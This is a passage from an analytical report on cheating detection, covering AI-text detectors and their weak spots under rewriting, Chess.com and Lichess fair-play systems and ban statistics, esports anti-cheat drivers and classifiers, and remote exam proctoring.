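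A classifier trained on output from the same model version it was tested on caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. One trained only on the same company's earlier versions caught at least 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that could be tested this way, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta. The same approach had caught more than 99% of rewrites by Meta's previous model.

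The failures came with sudden changes in vocabulary rather than with time. The more two models' word frequencies differed, the worse a classifier trained on one did on the other. Classifiers trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-4, so updating a detector can make it miss text from older models that people still use.

Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering all 23 versions. The first ran 23 specialised classifiers together and flagged an abstract if any one of them did. It caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. That share would have been about 21% if the classifiers had made independent errors. The second, a single classifier trained on all 23 versions, flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

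They also tested version 3.3.2 of Pangram, which journals and conferences were using. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. The share of rewrites it labelled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. The share it missed also varied by subject, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences.

These misses are consistent with the detection rates of 97% or more in the earlier tests, because Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts were short and scientific, and their content came from human researchers. Pangram may also have fixed the problem since, as it retired that version at the end of September 2026. But a journal that relied on the earlier benchmarks would have had no reason to expect these misses.

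### Rewriting and shared drafting

Rewriting AI text can make it much harder to detect, but the effect varies widely between detectors and studies. Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through a commercial rewriting tool. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most genres, while Originality.ai missed about 5% of the longer ones and up to 21% of the shorter ones. Pangram still caught almost all the longer passages. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, detectors missed more than 96% of the AI rewrites after similar treatment.

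An average over many kinds of rewriting can make evasion look like a minor problem. *MELD* (2026), whose developers built a competing detector, reports that GPTZero caught 95.7% of unaltered AI texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Across all conditions, including attempts at evasion, it caught 92.9%, but this average combines texts that are easy to catch with others that may be very hard.

Detectors often flag the writing of honest people who use AI only for light corrections. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), a language model made "extremely minor" improvements to human texts, after which ZeroGPT flagged 32% of them, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, GPTZero flagged 38–49% of lightly edited research abstracts and Pangram flagged 64–80%. A student who asks a chatbot to tidy up an essay may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who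 disguises an essay the chatbot wrote.

Flagging a text because AI corrected its grammar is correct if the course bans all AI, but a false positive if the course allows grammar correction. Benchmarks also differ on how much editing makes a text count as AI prose. Some of the collections that Desai and colleagues used set the threshold at changes to about 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues left it out of that part of their comparison. The best language models correctly labelled the prose in 77–81% of texts that combined human ideas with AI wording, compared with at least 96% of texts written entirely by AI.

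Some detectors offer a "mixed" label for text written partly by a person and partly by AI, but it is less reliable. When Isley and colleagues counted GPTZero's mixed results as AI use and also accepted its lower-confidence results, the false-positive rate per essay rose about tenfold.

Wording is even weaker evidence when a student takes ideas from a chatbot but writes the essay unaided. The tests by Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas. One model, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised the source of the ideas in 98% of these stories, but the other leading models did so in only 30–80%. These were complete stories built on AI ideas, and an essay that borrows a single argument contains much less to detect.

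It is also difficult to find the AI-written sentences in a text that people and AI wrote together. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes tests in which detectors did poorly when the AI passages were short, when human and AI passages alternated often, or when a person had edited the AI's sentences.

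## What online chess platforms report

An online chess platform runs the software people play on, so it can record how long each move took and compare a game with the account's other activity, whereas an AI-text detector usually has only the finished text to analyse. The largest platform, Chess.com, analysed about 20 million games a day in early 2025 and closed about 3,500 accounts a day for breaking its fair-play rules.

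### What the platforms look at

The core of Chess.com's system is a statistical model of how likely a human is to match an engine's top choices, according to a company statement quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Here's how AI is upholding integrity in chess* (2022). Regan's model starts from the same idea. Chess.com says in *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* that it combines the result with more than 100 other features of a player's games, and also considers behaviour and account data. It keeps the details secret to avoid helping cheats, so outsiders can't tell, for example, how much weight it gives to thinking times.

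Chess.com has shown a few outsiders more of its cheat-detection system than it has made public. It says that Natesh Pillai, a Harvard statistician, examined its algorithms in 2016 and confirmed that they worked as intended. It also says that the US chess federation endorsed the system in 2020. Several grandmasters have praised it after signing non-disclosure agreements. Chess.com gives no error rates from any of these reviews, and the system has changed since.

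Lichess, a free platform, links to its public source code from its *Changelog*. For years, the code has included warning flags for unusually few mistakes, very even thinking times, a lack of fast moves and frequent "blurs", which are moves made after the game window has lost focus. People usually recapture a piece at once and think longer about a hard decision, so someone who spends six seconds on both may be copying an engine's moves. A blur may mean the player looked at an engine in another window or that a message arrived, and using an engine on a separate phone causes no blur.

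Complaints from opponents help platforms decide whom to check. A complaint on Chess.com almost always triggers an automatic review of some of the accused player's games, and complaints lead to thousands of closures a month, according to the *Fair Play Update* (2026) for March. The company finds most of the accounts it closes by other means. It says it would not close an account on even a top player's word unless its own team confirmed the cheating. Using complaints only to prompt checks is sensible, given how poorly Smerdon's players judged their opponents.

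Since July 2026, Lichess has sent players a message when it acts on their complaints. Feedback helped readers learn to recognise AI text, but players get these messages only when Lichess agrees with them, so they may learn less from their false suspicions.

### Automatic bans and human review

Software closes 85% to 90% of the banned Chess.com accounts without human review. Players with chess titles, such as grandmasters, get a human review because they can play extremely well without help. *Titled Review Process Explained* (2025), by Kassa Korley, a senior adviser at Chess.com, describes a committee of eight analysts, each a titled player, a statistics expert or both. For the three or four most prominent cases each week, some members present the strongest arguments for and against closing the account, and discussion lasts 30 to 60 minutes per player. The analysts then vote for "conclusive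 cheating", "inconclusive" or "no concern".

Chess.com closes an account only if its analysts vote unanimously that the cheating is conclusive. This protects honest players from one analyst's mistake, but it lets a cheat keep playing if a single analyst has doubts. The votes aren't independent, because the analysts work from the same data. If the model underestimates a fast-improving player, they may all see the same misleading figures.

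Chess.com used to keep most closures of titled players' accounts private. According to *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* (TarjeiJS, 2024), it announced in July 2024 that it would publicly mark accounts closed for cheating in prize events, or in casual games on a second-chance account. Closures of accounts held by players under 18 remain private.

### Closures since 2025

The table gives Chess.com's published counts. They come from its fair-play page, the monthly *Fair Play Update* (2026) and its predecessors, and three newsletters: *From Chess.com Open To Opening Repertoires, Everything's Open* (2026) for March 2026, *Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com* (2026) for May, and *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026) for June.

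| Period | Accounts closed | Titled players among them |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | about 314,000 | 34 |
| June 2025 | 119,000 | 25 |
| July 2025 | 116,000 | 20 |
| August 2025 | 123,000 | 16 |
| September 2025 | nearly 125,000 | 24 |
| October 2025 | about 105,000 | 18 |
| November 2025 | 126,000 | 16 |
| December 2025 | 136,000 | 11 |
| January 2026 | 152,000 | 11 |
| March 2026 | 130,217 | 18 |
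| May 2026 | 163,856 | 20 |
| June 2026 | 148,623 | 18 |

Chess.com closed about 412,000 accounts in the first quarter of 2026, 31% more than a year earlier. Its average number of daily users grew by 18% over the same period, so user growth explains only part of the increase. The rest could come from more cheating, better detection or a lower standard of evidence, but the counts are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Chess.com does change its rules, and it introduced new automatic bans in October 2025, according to that month's *Fair Play Update* (2025).

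The percentages are also hard to compare. Chess.com closed the accounts of 0.48% of active users in December 2025 and 0.52% in January 2026, which implies 28 to 29 million active users. In July 2025, TarjeiJS's *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures* gave a figure of 0.3%. With 119,000 closures the month before, that would mean nearly 40 million active users. Because the platform was still growing, the percentages are probably based on different definitions of active users, so the increase doesn't show that cheating became more common.

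The totals of closed accounts include accounts closed for "sandbagging", in which players lose on purpose to face weaker opponents later, as well as those closed for engine use. They may also count one person more than once, because a person can open several accounts. In mid-2025, nearly 40% of the closed accounts were at most two weeks old, and some of these may have belonged to people whom Chess.com had already banned.

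The median closed account had played 52 games, 17% fewer than in December 2024. TarjeiJS takes this as a sign that Chess.com is catching cheats faster. It could be, but the median would also fall if more cheats started using an engine in their first games, or if the system improved only at catching obvious cheats.

### Why appeals do not give an error rate

In the first three months of 2025, Chess.com reviewed about 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2% of them, or about 56. That is one successful appeal for every 5,600 closures, though the share of closures that were wrong may be higher.

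There were only about 9% as many appeals as closures. Some honest players may have given up or opened a new account instead, while some cheats may have appealed because they had nothing to lose. Chess.com also judges the appeals itself. A player accused on the basis of secret statistics can do little except deny cheating, so a rejected appeal shows only that the company stands by its decision.

Confessions are better evidence, and Chess.com says it has received hundreds, some from titled players. One anonymous grandmaster admitted using an engine in only two games, both against the same opponent, starting around move 15 or 17. But we can't infer much about more than 100,000 closures a month from hundreds of confessions over many years. In several published confessions, the player also asks for another chance, and the hope of getting one could give even an innocent player a reason to confess.

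Chess.com acknowledges that it accepts "a very small number" of wrongful closures, and says that a much stricter standard of proof would let tens of thousands of cheats continue. Even a very low false-positive rate can harm many people. If 1% of the closures in January 2026 were mistakes, about 1,500 honest people would have lost their accounts that month, although the false-positive rate among some 29 million active users would have been only about one in 19,000.

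The detection rate is just as uncertain because nobody knows how many cheaters went undetected. Assuming every closure was correct, Chess.com caught about half the cheaters if 1% of active users cheated that month, and about a quarter if 2% did. Chess.com says its research shows that fewer than 1% of players cheat, but a count of its closures can't confirm this.

### Estimating cheating in Titled Tuesday

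Chess.com has tried to use Titled Tuesday, its weekly blitz tournament for titled players, to estimate the number of cheats without identifying them. Its first report compared how often lower-rated players won there and in over-the-board blitz, and found little sign of widespread cheating. Regan broadly agreed in *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions*. For his own calculation, he used formulas based on over-the-board blitz from 2019 and subtracted 60 rating points because Titled Tuesday was slightly faster.

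Such a comparison can rule out cheating by a large part of the field, but not by a few players. If 2% of the players gained 150 rating points from an engine, the average would rise by only three points. A small error in the 60-point adjustment could hide that increase.

The second report, *Estimating Cheating Rates in Titled Tuesday* (2024), looked for individual players who scored higher than expected. Chess.com's fair-play team built a model that uses ratings, piece colour and several other factors to predict the chances of a win, draw or loss in each game. They then simulated every tournament thousands of times and calculated a range for each player that covered at least 95% of their simulated scores. They counted players who scored above their range as overperformers.

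Some honest players will always overperform by luck. The team therefore subtracted the number of overperformers expected in the simulations and divided the surplus by the number of participants. On 18 July 2023, 438 people played in the late event. Eight overperformed, and the model expected five:

estimated cheating rate = (8 − 5) ÷ 438 = 0.68%

A single event's result is weak evidence of cheating, since 17% of the simulations with no cheating also produced eight or more overperformers. Between November 2020 and March 2024, slightly under two-thirds of the events had a rate above zero, and 99% had a rate below 2%. The team concluded that most events had at least one cheater. But chance alone would produce a rate above zero in around half of events with no cheating, so a positive rate doesn't show that somebody cheated in that event.

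The calculation also assumes that every cheat overperforms. A player who uses an engine to score 7 instead of 5 may stay within the predicted range. If a share p of cheats and a share q of honest players overperform, then

number of cheats = surplus ÷ (p − q)

In the July event, q was about 5 ÷ 438, or 1.1%. The estimate changes a great deal with p, which nobody knows.

| Share of cheats who overperform | Estimated cheats | Estimated cheating rate |
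|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 6 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 34 | 7.7% |

Chess.com's account closures suggest that the first row is too optimistic. The company closed the accounts of 3.6% of the 674 players who overperformed at least once in one year, and 0.7% of the 3,666 who never did, for cheating in Titled Tuesday. That is about 24 and 26 players, so roughly half of the cheats Chess.com identified never overperformed that year.

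Because occasional cheats could escape detection in a single event, the team repeated the analysis on groups of 10 and 20 consecutive events. The estimates rose, but most stayed below 2%. Grouping doesn't correct for the model having learned from earlier Titled Tuesday games. The team removed games by banned players, but undetected cheats remained in the data, and engine use had raised their ratings. A cheat who gets the same help every week will therefore seem to perform normally.

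The company also found that its estimates closely matched the 1.1% of participants whose accounts it closed for cheating in Titled Tuesday that year. But the 1.1% counts anyone caught cheating at any time during the year, while the estimates cover one event at a time. If players cheat only occasionally, the yearly share should be much higher than the share in any one event. The match therefore only weakly supports the estimates and the report's closing statement that more than 98% of titled players play fairly.

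### Before and after Proctor

In September 2025 Chess.com made its monitoring program, Proctor, mandatory for prize events. Proctor shows staff the player from the front and back, records sound, and displays the player's desktop and running programs. Staff had previously used Zoom to watch some of the players, often those who had recently done unusually well. More than 500 titled players were already using Zoom or Proctor in prize events by early 2025, so the new requirement extended monitoring from some players to nearly all.

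*Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events* (Korley, 2025) reports that closures of titled players' accounts for cheating in prize events fell by 50% after Proctor became mandatory, compared with the period from June until then. Seven of the prize-event closures came from events that did not use Proctor. After the requirement began, Chess.com closed six accounts for violations seen through Proctor, mostly for impersonation or help from another person, and had video evidence in each case. It found one case of engine use on Proctor, from before the full launch.

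Chess.com closed almost as many titled players' accounts from September to November (58) as from June to August (61). Rozovsky, Chess.com's director of fair play, reports in *Fair Play Update* (2025) that most of the September closures came from casual games. Korley attributes the increase in closures from casual games to staff having more time to review those games. Some cheaters may also have moved to casual games to avoid the cameras, and the closure counts fit either explanation.

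Titled Tuesday also began a new season at the same time, in which the top six players would qualify for the Esports World Cup, according to *Everything "Fall"ing Into Place As Titled Tuesday Autumn Split Underway*. This gave players more reason to cheat but also more to lose. The July *Fair Play Update* (2025) explains that Chess.com had improved its review tools over the summer and was searching old games for past cheating. An account closed in one month may therefore have belonged to someone who cheated much earlier.

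Proctor probably reduced engine use in prize events, because a player on two cameras has fewer ways to consult an engine. But the 50% figure measures account closures, which would also fall if cheaters found a way around the cameras. Chess.com could test the effect better by repeating its Titled Tuesday estimate for the months before and after September 2025, since it uses players' scores, which don't depend on whom its staff ban.

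Monitoring also causes problems for honest players. In early 2026 the grandmasters Fabiano Caruana and Raunak Sadhwani complained publicly after receiving no points for rounds of the Chess.com Open. The company later said it would pair disconnected players into the next round of titled prize events, according to *State of Chess*. It also said that many of the problems blamed on Proctor came from players' own connections or devices.

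### Smart glasses and identity checks

In October 2026 a developer combined camera-equipped glasses with the engine Stockfish to suggest moves during a game, according to IBTimes UK's *'Ruined Chess for Everyone'* (2026). The system is experimental and could be used for training, but it raised fears of cheating that is hard to notice. Glasses look ordinary on camera, and monitoring the player's computer won't reveal an engine running elsewhere. Chess.com already restricts another wearable device in Titled Tuesday, where only streamers may wear headphones and staff can ask them to take the headphones off.

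FIDE brought scanners to the 2026 Candidates tournament. World Chess, which runs FIDE's official online platform, dismissed them in an opinion article as only the appearance of security. It put the chance of successful electronic cheating there at roughly zero, since there were only eight players and arbiters and cameras were already watching them. The article offers no data for that estimate, and its argument applies less well to an open tournament with hundreds of players and a few arbiters.

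Timur Turlov, a candidate in FIDE's presidential election that September, proposed face recognition for competitive online chess, according to World Chess' *Turlov Wants Facial Recognition And AI In FIDE War On Chess Cheating*. The system would compare a professional's face with a known picture and stop other players from holding several competitive accounts. That could prevent impersonation and make it harder for banned players to return, though FIDE would have to decide who stores the data and how to protect it. A player could still pass the face check and then use smart glasses.

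## Cheat detection in esports

A cheating program in a shooting game usually needs a direct connection to the game, the screen or the mouse, because its help has to arrive within a fraction of a second. A cheating chess player has more time, and can read a move from smart glasses and play it ten seconds later.

Aimbots move the player's crosshair onto an opponent, triggerbots fire as soon as the crosshair is on an opponent, and wallhacks show opponents who are behind walls. *XGuardian* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) describes how sellers bundle these programs and how buyers can turn down the help to look like ordinary players. A cautious user might show hidden opponents only on the small map in the corner of the screen.

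A conventional aimbot reads opponents' positions from the game's memory, calculates where to aim and sends the movement to the game as if it came from the mouse. *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* (2026) describes a newer kind, the visual aimbot, which works from the picture on the screen. Its developers mark the opponents in recorded footage and use the images to train a machine-vision model. During a match, the model draws a box around each opponent it recognises, and the program moves the crosshair there. A visual aimbot can't find an opponent behind a wall, because it has only the picture the player sees. But it never accesses the game's memory, where anti-cheat software is most likely to notice a cheat.

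### Checks on the player's computer

Most competitive games come with software that searches the player's computer for known cheats and signs of tampering. A cheat can hide from this software by running with higher privileges. Several publishers have therefore put part of their anti-cheat software in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every other program. Riot Games uses a kernel driver called Vanguard for its shooting game *Valorant*, and Electronic Arts uses one called Javelin for *Battlefield 6*.

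A kernel driver can inspect other drivers and control which devices the game accepts. Koskinas, a member of Riot's anti-cheat team, reports in *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record* (January 2025) that Vanguard rejects input from any device other than the player's main mouse. But the driver can't inspect a cheat that runs on a second computer and reads the game's memory through a direct memory access device, the kind of hardware Araujo used.

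Publishers try to block these devices with a hardware feature that controls which components may read memory. GameRiv's *VALORANT Vanguard Update Turns Expensive Cheating Hardware Into "$6K Paperweights"* reports that Riot used it in May 2026 to stop many of the devices from working with *Valorant*. The protection depends on the computer's own hardware, and Mohamed, another member of Riot's team, described a flaw in various motherboards that allowed code to be injected unnoticed. Riot then told affected players, through Vanguard, to update their motherboards' software.

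Riot often waits before banning a cheat it has detected. If it blocked each method immediately, cheat developers could keep changing their program until the block stopped working. The delay keeps them from learning which change led to detection, but honest players face the cheat for longer.

### What the server can withhold and record

A game server can also make wallhacks less useful by sending each player's computer only the positions of opponents who are visible or about to become visible. The server has to send positions slightly early so that opponents don't appear too late on slow connections, which means a wallhack still gives some warning. Withholding positions does nothing against an aimbot, which needs only the positions of opponents the player can already see.

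The server's record of a match is harder to tamper with than anything on the player's computer. A classifier can search it for aim or movement that people rarely produce, and may catch a cheat using hardware that no scan would find, but it can't identify the cause of the unusual play. Riot also looks for play far above an account's normal standard to catch people who let a stronger player use their account, though a sudden jump in skill could also come from an aimbot or honest improvement. Riot has punished 296,416 accounts for manipulating their ranks, according to Out of Games' *Riot's Vanguard Anti-Boost Hits VALORANT as 296K Accounts Punished for Rank Manipulation*.

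Human reviewers can watch a replay and judge context, such as whether a player who turned towards a hidden opponent could have heard footsteps. But they are slow, and a careful wallhack user may look like a player with good instincts.

### Valve's VACnet

Valve combined a classifier with human review in *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. In the review system, called Overwatch, experienced players watched replays of people whom others had reported and decided whether they had cheated. Reviewers convicted in 15–30% of cases, according to the Harvard student essay *Valve using machine learning and deep learning to catch cheaters on CS:GO*.

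In early 2017 Valve added VACnet, a neural network that chose more cases for the reviewers. It used the server's record, mainly the small changes in a player's aim around each shot, and needed no monitoring software on the player's computer. Valve trained it on the reviewers' verdicts and retrained it regularly. McDonald (2018), the Valve engineer who presented the system, said it picked up new kinds of cheating within hours of their appearing.

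Valve designed VACnet to select better cases for human reviewers and left the verdict to them, as Edgegap's *Anti Cheat Deep Dive* explains. McDonald says in PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* that reviewers convicted in 80–95% of the cases VACnet submitted. If the earlier rate was 15–30%, these cases were roughly three to six times as likely to end in a conviction.

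Like Chess.com's closure counts, VACnet's conviction rate does not show how many cheaters escaped. It also does not show how many convictions were correct, because the reviewers who judged VACnet's cases came from the same group that had trained it. Human review protects players from the network's own mistakes, but not from those it learned from the reviewers. For example, if reviewers tended to mistake very fast honest aim for an aimbot, VACnet would learn to send them more fast players, and they would convict those players too.

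McDonald also said that some types of cheat had become a hundred times less common. That is better evidence that VACnet worked, although cheaters may have changed their methods to avoid it.

Valve replaced the game with *Counter-Strike 2* in 2023. The new game includes VAC Live, a system that can end a match as soon as it detects a cheat. In 2024, Valve began testing a new version of VACnet on a limited number of matches. The company keeps the design of its anti-cheat systems secret, so most of what outsiders know about such classifiers comes from academic studies.

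### Two classifiers for Counter-Strike 2

In *AntiCheatPT*, Loo, Lužkov and Burelli (2025) collected 795 *Counter-Strike 2* matches from a public website. Their model is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. For every kill, it estimates the probability that the killer was cheating, using data from the 3.5 seconds before the kill and the half-second after it. The game updates 64 times a second, so this gives 256 moments, each with 44 numbers describing details such as the two players' positions, the weapon and the noise they made.

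The model correctly classified 89.2% of 12,675 test kills from matches it had not trained on, with a detection rate of 63.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because the rates imply that cheaters made 22.6% of the test kills, while the stated counts give 17.7%.

A false-positive rate of 3.2% per kill is far too high to justify a ban based on one kill. If the errors were independent, an honest player with 20 kills would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. Loo and colleagues therefore recommend judging several kills together. Requiring five flagged kills out of 20 would reduce the chance to about one in 2,800, and a cheat who had help on every kill would almost certainly still reach five. But an honest player with an unusual style may trigger the same error repeatedly, and a cheat may use help on only two or three kills.

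Zhang and colleagues' XGuardian needs only two measurements, the vertical and horizontal angles of the player's view. From these it calculates the speed, acceleration and changes in direction of the player's aim around each kill, then combines the results from all the kills into one verdict on the player. They tested it on 5,486 players from the *Counter-Strike 2* platform 5EPlay. The platform's anti-cheat system made an initial selection, and people checked every label.

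The paper reports a best "recall" of 90.7% and a "false positive rate" of 4.1%. Zhang and colleagues average each measure over cheaters and honest players, weighted by group size, so these figures are not the detection rate and false-positive rate as usually defined. Recall calculated this way always equals accuracy, and their false-positive figure always equals 1 minus their averaged precision.

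The test group for that result contained 108 cheats and 1,711 honest players. Calling everyone honest would have been 94.1% accurate, which is better than XGuardian's 90.7%. The averages can be converted back into approximate counts:

| Player | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat | 101 | 7 |
| Honest | 162 | 1,549 |

XGuardian therefore caught about 94% of the cheaters and wrongly flagged about 9.5% of the honest players. If only 1% of players cheated, about one flag in eleven would be correct, so automatic bans would fall mostly on honest players. The flags could still be useful for choosing replays to review, especially as XGuardian also marks the most suspicious moments.

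### When earlier bans supply the labels

The easiest source of thousands of known cheaters for a researcher is a list of banned accounts. To check how reliable such a list would be, Loo and colleagues examined a sample of 50 matches in which Valve's anti-cheat system had since banned at least one player. Of the banned players, 92.6% appeared to have cheated in the match. The others may have cheated only in different matches. But the bans covered just 24.7% of the players who appeared to be cheating.

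Labels this incomplete can make a poor classifier look perfect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 players cheat and earlier bans caught the 25 most obvious. One classifier flags only those 25, while another flags all 100, and neither flags an honest player.

| Measure | Flags the 25 banned cheats | Flags all 100 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if everyone without a ban counts as honest | 100% | 92.5% |
| True accuracy | 92.5% | 100% |
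| True detection rate | 25% | 100% |

The better classifier appears to make 75 false accusations when it is scored against the bans. A developer who trusted that score would choose the classifier that just reproduces the old system's decisions.

Loo and colleagues avoided much of this problem by watching all 317 matches that contained a banned player. They labelled a player a cheat only if the evidence was beyond reasonable doubt, so cheats who looked ordinary still counted as honest. Their model's detection rate of 63.1% therefore applies to cheating that a careful viewer can recognise.

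HestiaNet, a classifier built by a teenage hobbyist, produced an impressive-looking but circular result. Its developer trained it on successful reports from Overwatch, then had it review new Overwatch cases. Of those 14,782 cases, 14,515 (98.2%) ended in a ban, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Teenager identifies over 14,000 CS:GO cheaters with homebrewed AI*. But Valve's network had probably selected many of the cases. If reviewers already convicted in 80–95% of them, a program that always answered "guilty" would have scored almost as well.

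### What the publishers report

Riot and EA both publish the share of matches that include a cheater. Koskinas put the share below 1% for ranked *Valorant* matches worldwide in January 2025. It had briefly reached 10% in Brazil, where simple screen-reading aimbots spread while Riot's staff were on holiday and could not release new detections. The median cheater Riot banned had played six games. Koskinas says fast bans encourage others to cheat as blatantly as possible while they can.

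EA counts a *Battlefield 6* match as "infected" if it includes a confirmed or suspected cheat. The table combines EA's reports on January (*Battlefield 6*, 2026), April and June.

| Month in 2026 | Infected matches, start of month | Infected matches, end of month | Cheating or tampering attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2.38% | 3.60% | 384,918 |
| April | 2.39% | 4.68% | 168,568 |
| June | 5.52% | 6.59% | 226,592 |

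EA revises these percentages as it gathers more evidence. Its figure for 31 December 2025 fell from 3.09% to 2.28% within a month. Better detection can also raise the percentages. EA attributed part of January's increase to detecting six more programs designed to avoid attention.

PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* asks how EA can count cheaters it can't find. Including suspects partly solves this, because EA can then count people it lacks the evidence to ban. The count still misses cheaters who raise no suspicion, and some of the suspects will be innocent. EA's signals include complaints from players. In Smerdon's chess experiment, such complaints depended more on the accuser's own blunders than on what the opponent did.

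A match with more players is more likely to include a cheater, so the higher figures for *Battlefield 6* don't show that its players cheat more than *Valorant* players. A *Valorant* match has ten players, while the largest standard *Battlefield 6* matches have 64. If one player in 1,000 cheated in each game, about 1% of ten-player matches and 6% of 64-player matches would include at least one cheater.

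Activision says it stopped 97% of the cheats it detected in *Call of Duty* within 30 minutes, according to Insider Gaming. The figure measures how quickly Activision acts once it detects a cheat, not how many cheats it detects.

EA's *Raising the Bar* (2026) gives a false accusation rate below 1% but does not explain what the percentage refers to. EA says Javelin protected 57.1 million players over the year. If 1% of honest players were wrongly banned, that would be about 570,000 people. If the rate instead means that fewer than 1% of bans are wrong, the number could be far smaller, but calculating it requires knowing how many bans EA issued.

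### Waves of mistaken bans

On 18 November 2026, an update to the shooting game *Apex Legends* caused about 1,000 players to be wrongly banned. *Apex Legends Reverses About 1,000 Incorrect Bans After Anti-Cheat Error* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the developer, Respawn, disabled the faulty detection and had reversed all the bans by the next day. For comparison, Respawn banned 10,909 accounts in one week that March, according to *Apex Legends Anti Cheat Team Bans 10,909 Accounts* (Aziz, 2026).

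A software error can affect everyone with the same device or settings at once, so a wave of false bans is easier to notice than a classifier's repeated mistakes about a few unusual players. Respawn could also undo every ban from the faulty detection without deciding each case separately.

Combining several detections doesn't always prevent such errors. In September 2026, Activision's anti-cheat system banned the professional *Call of Duty* player FormaL during a public test of a new game. Activision reversed the ban and blamed an overlap between separate detections (Parreno, 2026, *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player*). Two detections are much stronger evidence than one only if the same innocent behaviour doesn't trigger both.

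Human review can fail. The game *WARDOGS* uses AI to find suspects and people to check them. A moderator permanently banned a streamer who had reported a cheater, apparently after confusing the streamer with the cheater. *新作FPSの「AIアンチチート」で有名配信者が誤BAN、CEOが謝罪* (yasimas, 2026) reports that the developer quickly reversed the ban and that its chief executive apologised.

FormaL and the streamer were able to draw public attention to their cases. Parreno asks whether Activision would have reversed the ban of someone without an audience. The known errors are therefore a poor guide to how many players have failed to get a wrongful ban reversed.

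Hardware bans can also punish someone other than the cheat. In October 2026 a *Valorant* player claimed to have inherited a ban with a second-hand processor, though Riot's head of anti-cheat disputed parts of the story (Litchfield, 2026, *Valorant player claims to have inherited hardware ban through secondhand CPU*). Respawn has admitted that its hardware-ban system wrongly flagged some devices, which made it harder to restore accounts that cheats had taken over from their owners.

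### Objections to privileged drivers

A kernel driver has enough access to read private files or damage the operating system, and an attacker who found a flaw in it might gain the same access. *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (2024) compares four anti-cheat systems with rootkits, malicious software that hides deep inside a computer. It classifies Vanguard and FACEIT Anti-Cheat, but not BattlEye or Easy Anti-Cheat, as rootkit-like because they use similar methods. The comparison is about how the software works and is not evidence that Riot or FACEIT has spied on players.

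Players also objected that Vanguard started when the computer booted and kept running when no game was open, according to PC Gamer's *Valorant cheating 'at an all-time low'*. Since June 2026, players of Riot's games on some Windows 11 computers have had the option of running it only while they play. GamerGuru's *League of Legends Vanguard on-demand mode* (2026) says their computers must first pass Riot's security checks.

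EA replies that it needs kernel access to detect cheats that run outside the game. Javelin runs only while a protected game is open, and it removes itself once the player has uninstalled all such games. These limits shorten the time in which something can go wrong, but they don't reduce the driver's powers while it runs. Players have to trust what EA says about how the driver uses those powers.

The technical argument for privileged drivers is strongest against cheats that run in the kernel, since a less privileged program can't reliably find them. It is weaker against visual aimbots and programs on a second computer. Loo and colleagues argue that server-side classifiers can find hardware cheats without privileged access. But the error rates in their study and in *XGuardian* are too high for a classifier to replace the driver yet, and Riot uses both a driver and classifiers.

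Strict hardware requirements also exclude honest players with older or badly configured computers. EA planned to enforce a check that uses a security chip to confirm that nobody has tampered with the computer. EA (2026) estimated that enforcing it would affect 1.24% of active accounts. Most belonged to people who were deliberately evading EA's checks, but some belonged to honest players who needed an update from their motherboard's manufacturer. EA therefore relaxed the rule and issued warnings first. In August, EA said cheaters had taken advantage of the delay.

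### Online qualifiers and in-person finals

EA has considered applying some requirements only to official tournaments, according to its update on *Battlefield 6*. This would spare casual players the most intrusive checks while protecting the events where cheaters can win money. Epic Games already has special computer requirements for *Fortnite* tournaments.

In an online qualifier, the player owns the computer and may have hours to prepare it, so the organiser depends on anti-cheat software, telemetry and sometimes cameras. At an in-person final, the organiser can supply identical computers, restrict what players install and have a referee stand behind the players, which makes a hidden memory-reading device much harder to use. But players often bring their own mice and keyboards, which the organiser also has to check.

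Supplied computers help only if the organiser controls them properly. Koskinas reports that many internet cafés in Turkey had computers with cheats already installed by earlier customers or the owner. Riot had exempted cafés from hardware bans so that one customer's cheating would not shut out the next, but it began withdrawing the exemption from repeat offenders. Even professional events have failed to control their computers properly. For example, Kumawat had his cheating program at an in-person tournament.

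## Exams, coursework and peer review

A student who takes an exam at home controls the computer, as a player in an online qualifier does. But the student's cheating is harder to detect, because it may involve only reading an answer from a phone and typing it in.

### Remote proctoring

Exam bodies that let people sit exams at home usually rely on remote proctoring. The student shows an identity card to the webcam, then turns the camera around the room for a "room scan". A locked browser fills the screen and blocks other tabs and programs. During the exam, either a person watches the video live, or software records the student and marks suspicious moments for staff to check later. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Online Proctoring* describes the second arrangement. The university uses Proctorio, and staff can review the images, sound and screen activity after the exam.

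Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, tested Proctorio at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The program combines measurements such as sound, head movement and eye movement into a suspicion level from 0 to 100, and by default treats 60 or more as high. The researchers paid 30 computer science students to take a mock exam. They asked six to cheat by technical means of their own choice, five to act nervously and the other 19 to behave normally. Staff who didn't know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings, using the software's marks as a guide.

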